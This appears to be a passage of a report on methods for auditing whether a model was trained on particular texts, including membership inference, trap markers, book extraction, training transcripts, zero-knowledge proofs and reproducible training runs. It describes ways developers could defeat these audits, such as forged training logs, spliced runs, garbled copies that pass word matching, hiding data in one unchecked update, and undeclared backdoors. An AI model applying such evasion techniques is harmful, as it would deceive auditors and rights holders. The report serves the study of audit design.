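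Banaei and colleagues found a more extreme case. Most of the text they inserted came from scientific papers, which made the model better at predicting other papers it had never seen. These unseen papers gained an average of 0.042 per token on the log scale, more than the 0.023 that an inserted paper gained over its partner. When the researchers compared 13 unseen papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly flagged the papers as training data more than 99.9 percent of the time. Testing more papers would not have helped, because the whole group shared this bias.

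Unsuitable data can also hide real evidence. Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched their documents, which changed AUCs by as much as 0.42. For one collection of mathematical web pages, this raised one method's AUC by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that the problem has no solution for ordinary documents. The false-positive rate that matters in court is the chance that this developer's model would have given this document such a high score without training on it. Measuring this would require retraining the model without the document, which an outsider can't do without knowing what else was in the corpus. Even an author's unpublished drafts are an imperfect comparison, because publishing a book also produces reviews and quotations that the developer may have collected.

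Developers could also dispute a result in other ways. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022), Rezaei and Liu found that tests often flag unseen texts or images that closely resemble the training data. They warned that a developer could use this to discredit an auditor in front of a jury. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a developer could forge a training log to make it appear that the model was trained without the disputed item. Membership inference is therefore better suited to deciding where to look than to proving a case. A publisher could use a strong result for its whole archive to argue for a supervised search of the training data.

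### Markers planted before crawling

Rights holders can fix the false-positive problem for future publications by planting random markers in them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. If a model predicts the real number better than it predicts nearly all the others the site could have chosen, it probably trained on the marked article.

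The error rate follows from the random choice. Suppose the publisher draws one marker from *N* possibilities and counts the test as positive if the model ranks the real one among its *k* most predictable. If the model has not seen the marker, then

false-positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*.

For example, the publisher could write 1,000 similar sentences, publish one at random, and require it to rank in the top ten. The false-positive rate would be at most 1 percent, whatever else was in the corpus. The publisher doesn't need a reference model or a set of documents known to be unused, because the 999 unpublished sentences are a fair comparison. To show that it didn't choose the sentence after seeing the rankings, it could publish a hash commitment to the list and its choice beforehand.

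The guarantee limits false accusations, but it doesn't ensure that the test detects anything. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted invented passages in the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. They could detect only long passages repeated many times, with an AUC of 0.75. A single trap of this strength would rarely rank in the top 1 percent.

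Several traps would work better than one. Suppose a publisher writes 40 pairs of passages, publishes one from each pair by coin toss, and counts how often the model assigns a higher probability to the published one. A model that had not trained on the published passages would do so in 28 or more pairs less than 1 percent of the time. A model that had trained on them, with a 75 percent chance of success on each pair, would reach 28 about 82 percent of the time if the pairs are independent.

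Developers routinely delete repeated text, which could remove the traps by accident. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes varying the wording of each copy to prevent this, but acknowledges that traps can make a page harder to read and that a determined developer could still remove them. A positive result also can't show where the developer got the text, since another site may have copied the page containing the trap. Traps don't help an author whose book was already online before she added one.

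### Books that commercial models can repeat

Extraction needs no comparison set. If a model produces several pages of a novel almost word for word, and those pages were not in its prompt, coincidence is not a realistic explanation. Zhang and colleagues consider this sound evidence that the model was trained on the text, unlike ordinary membership inference.

Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, using 13 books, 11 of them under copyright in the United States. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book nearly word for word and in the right order. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered in one run with each model.

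| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers also recovered nearly all of three other books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of them under copyright. These results are strong evidence that the developers trained on the recovered text. They don't show whether the text came from a purchased copy, a pirate archive or many long quotations elsewhere, although quotations are an unlikely source for an entire novel.

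Most of the other attempts recovered 10 percent of a book or less. The researchers had mostly chosen famous books that another model was known to have memorised, so extraction would probably recover less of an obscure novel. An author who can extract little or none of her book also learns very little about whether it is in the corpus. GPT-4.1, for example, refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so its 4 percent may reflect its safeguards more than its training data.

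Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well membership inference detected it. An author who finds nothing with one test therefore still has reason to try the other. Extraction may also matter more in court. In two American cases, Ahmed and colleagues note, the judges pointed out that the plaintiffs had not shown the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books.

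### What counts as "included"

Short passages are weaker evidence, because a model can complete text that its developer has removed from the corpus. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could produce exactly when given the first half. The model with 1.6 billion parameters could complete 151,598 such passages. After the researchers deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, the new model could still complete about 40 percent of them.

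The researchers found near-copies in the data, differing by a few words or characters, for every surviving passage whose origins they investigated. Other passages were predictable, such as a list of Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All*, a 2025 replication using OLMo 2 1B, found that many of the passages the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. This casts little doubt on the book results, which involve far longer and less predictable text. But a developer could truthfully say that a passage is not in its corpus even though its model can recite it.

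A broader definition of inclusion counts too much text as included. Liu and colleagues also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. A model trained on the remaining data could complete only about 1 percent of the passages, but the filter had removed 31 percent of the training data, compared with 0.05 percent for exact matching. Five tokens can be a phrase as common as "at the end of the", so almost any book would count as included in almost any corpus under this definition.

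Developers could also exploit a definition based on matching words. In another experiment, the researchers took recent texts, including part of a New York Times article, and made many garbled versions, for example by replacing some tokens at random. No version shared a long run of tokens with its original. After a little fine-tuning on these versions, several models could reproduce the originals almost exactly. A developer that did this could pass a word-matching audit of its corpus.

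Liu and colleagues conclude that a better measure of similarity would not be enough, because only someone who had the original could have produced the garbled versions. If a law gave authors a right to ask whether their work is in a corpus, it should therefore not define inclusion only by matching words. The definition could also cover whether the developer copied the work or made training data from it, and specify whether translations, paraphrases and other people's quotations count. To check the developer's answer, an auditor would need records of how the developer built the corpus as well as the finished text.

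## Proofs that tie a corpus to a trained model

An auditor can search a corpus in a secure enclave, and a hash commitment can show that the files have not changed. But neither method shows whether the developer left out some of the training data.

A proof of training data is meant to let a developer convince a verifier that it produced a particular model by training on a particular dataset and nothing else. The developer must keep special records during training, so these methods don't work for existing models whose developers kept none.

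### The training transcript

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, first stated the problem in this form. The obvious solution is to repeat the training and compare the results, but a government that did this for every model would spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues instead have the developer hand over a training transcript. It contains the data, the training code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved at intervals. The verifier then makes four checks:

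1. She confirms the starting point and the order of the data. The developer must hash its dataset before training and use the result to generate the model's random initial parameters and shuffle the documents. Any change to the data would change both, so the developer can't easily invent a false dataset that fits a finished model.
2. She tests what each checkpoint remembers. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. Each checkpoint should therefore remember the documents listed immediately before it best.
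3. She measures how far the parameters moved between checkpoints, since an unusual jump suggests that something is missing.
4. She retrains a few segments, starting from one checkpoint and comparing her result with the next.

Retraining never reproduces a checkpoint exactly on ordinary hardware, so the last check needs a tolerance. If the developer reports checkpoints *W*₀ and *W*₁, and the verifier's retraining from *W*₀ gives *V*, she accepts the segment when

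‖*V* − *W*₁‖ / [½(‖*V* − *W*₀‖ + ‖*W*₁ − *W*₀‖)] < ε.

The fraction is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance the parameters moved during the segment.

Choi and colleagues tried to fool their own checks using GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. In one attack, they joined the beginning of one training run to the end of another, which would hide any data that the second run used early on. The parameters jumped at the join, and the checkpoints after it showed no memorization of the data from before it. When the researchers added invented checkpoints to smooth the jump, the result failed the memorization test. Excluding retraining, the new checks used 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training.

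Hidden additions are much harder to catch. The memory test can't find them because the verifier doesn't have the hidden documents. Retraining detected extra data equal to 5 percent of a segment, but a segment in this experiment had about 490 million tokens, so 5 percent is roughly 190 novels' worth of text. A single pirated novel would be far harder to notice, and the verifier would probably not retrain the segment that contained it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, and call their strategies "not provably robust". Caution is justified because an earlier method, proof of learning, also relied on retraining parts of a log. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that researchers later forged logs that passed its check and took fewer resources to produce than honest training.

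The transcript also gives the verifier everything a developer wants to keep secret. The method does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the developer can't hash the data from those attempts before it exists.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind man that two balls have different colours. He hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat the test 20 times. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right every time would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which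 colour.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how this extends to a computation. The developer writes the computation as equations between whole numbers and commits to all the values in them, including every intermediate result. The developer then answers random challenges, and would almost certainly fail them if any value were false.

Random challenges can be far cheaper than repeating the work. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, and a method published by Rūsiņš Freivalds in 1979 checks whether *AB* = *C* by choosing a random vector *r* and testing whether

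*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the test takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion to compute *AB* the standard way. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime number *q*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*q*. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate versions of this idea and also hide the numbers.

### ZKAudit

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, a system that uses such proofs. The developer publishes a commitment to its dataset, takes the training order from a public source of random numbers, and produces a proof for every training step. It then publishes the proofs with a commitment to the final parameters, so anyone can verify that the committed data produced the committed model.

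An outsider can then send a question written as a program. The developer runs it on the same data and model, and returns the answer with another proof. The proof would fail if the developer deleted documents first or changed the answer afterwards, a check that ordinary remote queries lack.

In the copyright audit, the developer proves that no training image closely resembles a rightsholder's image. The proof cost $108 for a set of 1,020 flower photographs, or about 10 cents each. A more demanding audit cost $8,456 because it required training a film recommendation system twice to see how a change would affect it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this with the average financial audit of a large American company, which costs $13 million.

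The models were tiny, however. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the image classifier has 3.5 million parameters. At the highest precision, proving one training step on one image took 328 seconds, although verifying the proof took 10 milliseconds. The image experiments also fine-tuned existing models, so the proofs did not cover the original pretraining. At 10 cents per document, answering one copyright question about each of Olmo 3's 3.87 billion pretraining documents would cost about $400 million.

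ZKAudit hides the parameters but reveals the model's architecture. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) states that proofs of training generally expose the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. An auditor needs separate evidence that the committed data is valid and that the developer converted it correctly into the model's input format.

### Zero-knowledge proofs for language models

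Xia and colleagues report that researchers can now prove fine-tuning steps for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The proofs cover low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to the model and leaves the rest fixed. Proving a step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as running it. At that ratio, proving a month of training would take about 83 years on the same hardware.

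*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that also enforce a data policy. The proof fails if the developer trains on an item outside the permitted set or exceeds a quota. A developer that promised to fine-tune only on licensed sources could use such a proof, though someone would still have to establish which sources were licensed. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, are optimistic about proofs for the largest models, but nobody appears to have produced one.

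Liang and colleagues propose an alternative to proving every training step. The developer commits to a finished model, an auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. They estimate that the main operations would take 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proving time does not depend on the length of training, because the proof does not cover how the developer trained the model.

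This could still help an author get a trustworthy membership inference score for her book without seeing the model's parameters, though she would need a fair comparison to interpret the score.

### A record of every update

In September 2026, Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, presented a much faster method that relies on random spot checks. While the model trains, a program on the developer's own computers records each update, meaning each adjustment of the parameters after a batch of data. It works as follows:

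1. Before the update, the program records fingerprints of the parameters, the batch of data and the optimizer's state, which includes the running averages used to decide how far each parameter moves.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new parameters and state.
3. It hashes these entries together with the earlier record to get an unpredictable number. If the number falls in the lowest 1 percent of the possible range, the program repeats the update from the original inputs and compares the results.
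4. It signs the entry, which includes a hash of the previous one, and never uses the same signing key again.

The developer must commit to the result of each update before learning whether the program will repeat it, so the developer can't cheat only on updates that won't be repeated. Editing an old entry would also be detectable, because the hash in the next entry would no longer match. An outsider can verify the finished record without any retraining by checking the signatures, confirming that each update starts where the previous one ended, and matching the released model to a fingerprint in the record.

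The fingerprint of the parameters has to be quick to compute. For each row of *n* weights in the model, the program multiplies the row by a fixed random matrix *Q* with *n* rows and only *ℓ* columns. It then hashes the *ℓ* resulting numbers, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch. If somebody changes the row by *δ*, the sketch stays the same only if

*δQ* = 0.

Any *ℓ* rows of a random *Q* are linearly independent, so this can't happen if *δ* changes *ℓ* weights or fewer. With *ℓ* = 20, a cheating developer would have to change at least 21 weights in the row, in exactly the right proportions.

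### Inclusion and exclusion queries

The record also lets outsiders ask whether a text was in the training data (an inclusion query) or absent from it (an exclusion query). For every run of *L* consecutive tokens *d*₁, …, *d*_L, the program stores

*H* = *d*₁*a*^(*L*−1) + *d*₂*a*^(*L*−2) + … + *d*_L (mod *p*),

where *a* is a fixed number and *p* is a large prime. An author can compute the same hashes for her book and look for them in the record. If she finds none and the record is honest, the model did not train on any passage of *L* or more tokens exactly as it appears in her edition. Like other word-matching searches, this misses translations and paraphrases.

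Liu and Sharma describe the record as privacy-preserving, but these hashes seem to reveal too much. Subtracting *a* times one hash from the next gives

*H*₂ − *aH*₁ = *d*_(*L*+1) − *a*^*L* *d*₁ (mod *p*),

which depends on only two tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a computer could find both by trying every possible value of one. Unless the software has a protection that the published design lacks, anyone with the full list of hashes in order could probably reconstruct the training text. A developer with a secret corpus would need a safer way to answer queries.

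### Overhead, trust and the leaderboard

Liu and Sharma tested the system on a model with 2.02 billion parameters. With 1 percent of updates repeated, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The tests used two GPUs and 100 million tokens, so they show that the method is fast at that model size but not how it would perform over a full training run on thousands of GPUs.

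The method is cheap partly because it relies on several assumptions:

- The recording program runs on the developer's machine inside an obfuscated virtual machine, and the developer must be unable to forge its behaviour or extract its code. A zero-knowledge system could replace this assumption, but would be slower.
- The program shares its Python environment with the developer's code. Liu and Sharma block the easy ways of tampering with it, but call this protection "best-effort".
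- The verifier needs the initial parameters and the final model, so the public could not check a model that is available only through an online service.
- The initial parameters must not contain hidden information. A developer could otherwise train on pirated books first and start the record afterwards.

The obfuscated program is the weakest part. Liu and Sharma had an AI agent, Kimi K3, try to produce a valid but false record, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. This is mildly reassuring, but they acknowledge it was not a professional security audit. A company trying to avoid a lawsuit could spend months on the same problem.

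They have also launched a leaderboard of certified training runs. Developers stream their records to a website, which verifies the records and compares the data hashes with a central collection of known corpora. For each run, the website shows what share of the training text it could identify and where that text came from. But it does not verify how developers score their models, and it lists unverified runs too, so a place on the leaderboard does not guarantee that a result is sound.

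### How many false updates get caught

Suppose *k* updates used undeclared data and the program repeats each update with probability *p*. If repeating a false update always exposes it, each one escapes with probability 1 − *p*. The choices are independent, so

P(all *k* false updates escape) = (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| False updates | Chance that all escape if the program repeats 1% | Chance that all escape if it repeats 10% |
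|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 300 | 5% | Practically zero |

Random repetition therefore catches widespread cheating well but will probably miss a single false update. In a large run, one update can process several million tokens, enough for many novels. A developer could hide a novel in one update and escape detection 99 percent of the time. In their data tests, Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared text evenly through training and detected nearly every attack large enough to plant harmful behaviour. They did not test putting all the undeclared text in one place.

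A cheating developer could also restart training until no false update gets caught. Liu and Sharma prevent this by registering every attempt and treating an abandoned run as a failure. They say cheating would take about 100 full training runs on average, but that figure is too high when there are few false updates. The expected number of attempts is 1 / (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is about 1.01 for one false update and 20 for 300, so the registration rule is essential.

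The formula also overstates the chance of detection if the developer makes a change that the sketch can't detect and leaves the optimizer's state correct. The program then compares only one randomly chosen parameter from the repeated update. If 21 of 2 billion parameters are wrong, the chance of detecting the change is 0.01 × 21 / 2,000,000,000, or about one in 10 billion. The proof's guarantee is correspondingly weak in this case. Changing so few weights may not do anything useful in practice. Liu and Sharma tried to alter the behaviour of a model with 100 million parameters without changing its sketch, and the sketch detected every attempt they report.

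### OPEN-1B and exact reproduction

Another option is to publish everything and let anyone repeat the training, but rounding can prevent an exact match. If a computer kept only three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 would give 1000, because each 4 would be lost in rounding, while 1000 + (4 + 4) would give 1010. Different processors add numbers in different orders, so two runs of the same training procedure gradually diverge. A verifier therefore has to accept small differences, and a cheating developer might hide a small change among them.

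In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) eliminated these differences. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that fixes the order of every sum, the rounding rules, the random numbers and the sequence of documents, so ordinary processors, Nvidia GPUs and Apple computers all produce the same bits. The team used this software to train a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, and published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. A user can repeat a step on one computer and compare the result with the published hash. If the team had secretly added even a short document to that step, the hashes would almost certainly differ.

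The published mix has 450 billion tokens, more than the model trained on. The random seed determines the exact training sequence, so readers can work out which documents the developer used. In many releases, a surplus like this would leave them unsure.

Someone still has to repeat the steps. Training took 27.8 days on 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs, so repeating all 80,957 steps on a single H100 would take more than three and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many users will share the work. But if 80,957 people each picked a step at random, about 37 percent of the steps would go unchecked, because many people would pick the same ones. Assigning each person a different step would avoid this.

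Exact reproduction made training about five times slower than with standard software. Partly for this reason, the team trained OPEN-1B on only a tenth as much data as the Allen Institute used to pretrain OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. The table compares OPEN-1B with the other methods.

| Method | Who can see the data | Largest language or image model tested | Reported cost |
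|---|---|---|---|
| Training transcript (Choi and colleagues) | The verifier | 1 billion parameters for the memory test; 124 million for the attacks | 1.3% of training compute, plus retraining |
| ZKAudit | Nobody outside the company | 3.5 million parameters | Up to 328 seconds per image and step |
| Training Witnesses | Nobody by design, but the hashes may reveal the text | 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 1.19 times the training time |
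| OPEN-1B | Everyone | 1.61 billion parameters | About 5 times the training time |

### What a proof of training data leaves out

These demonstrations are all small compared with commercial training. OPEN-1B's 400 billion tokens are about 7 percent of what Olmo 3 was pretrained on, and Nvidia has trained models on more than 20 trillion. Most companies would not accept a fivefold slowdown at that scale. An overhead of 19 percent is more realistic, but a company would also have to let outsiders verify the final model, perhaps through an auditor bound to confidentiality.

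A proof also covers only the training it records. OPEN-1B's audit ends with pretraining, but developers often fine-tune a model afterwards. Test questions can enter the data at that stage, as when copies of ZebraLogic questions appeared in one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets. Developers may also edit or merge models, or give them documents to look up while answering. To verify the model that customers use, an auditor would need a record of every later change and a check that the company is serving the same version.

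Synthetic data creates a similar gap. If a private model trained on pirated books generated the training text for a public model, a proof for the public model would correctly show that its corpus contained no pirated books. The same problem affects the garbled newspaper articles described earlier, from which models learned to reproduce the originals. Closing this gap would require a proof for every model that generated training text, including other companies' models.

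Even a complete and correct proof does not show that the data was lawful or harmless. It can establish that a particular file was in the training data, but not that the author gave permission or that a court would consider the copying fair. Donaghy and colleagues describe OPEN-1B's four sources as permissively licensed, yet most of the text comes from web crawls, which can include copyrighted pages. ZKAudit also does not protect against planted documents. If the developer declares them with the rest of the data, the proof will be valid even though the model may have a backdoor.
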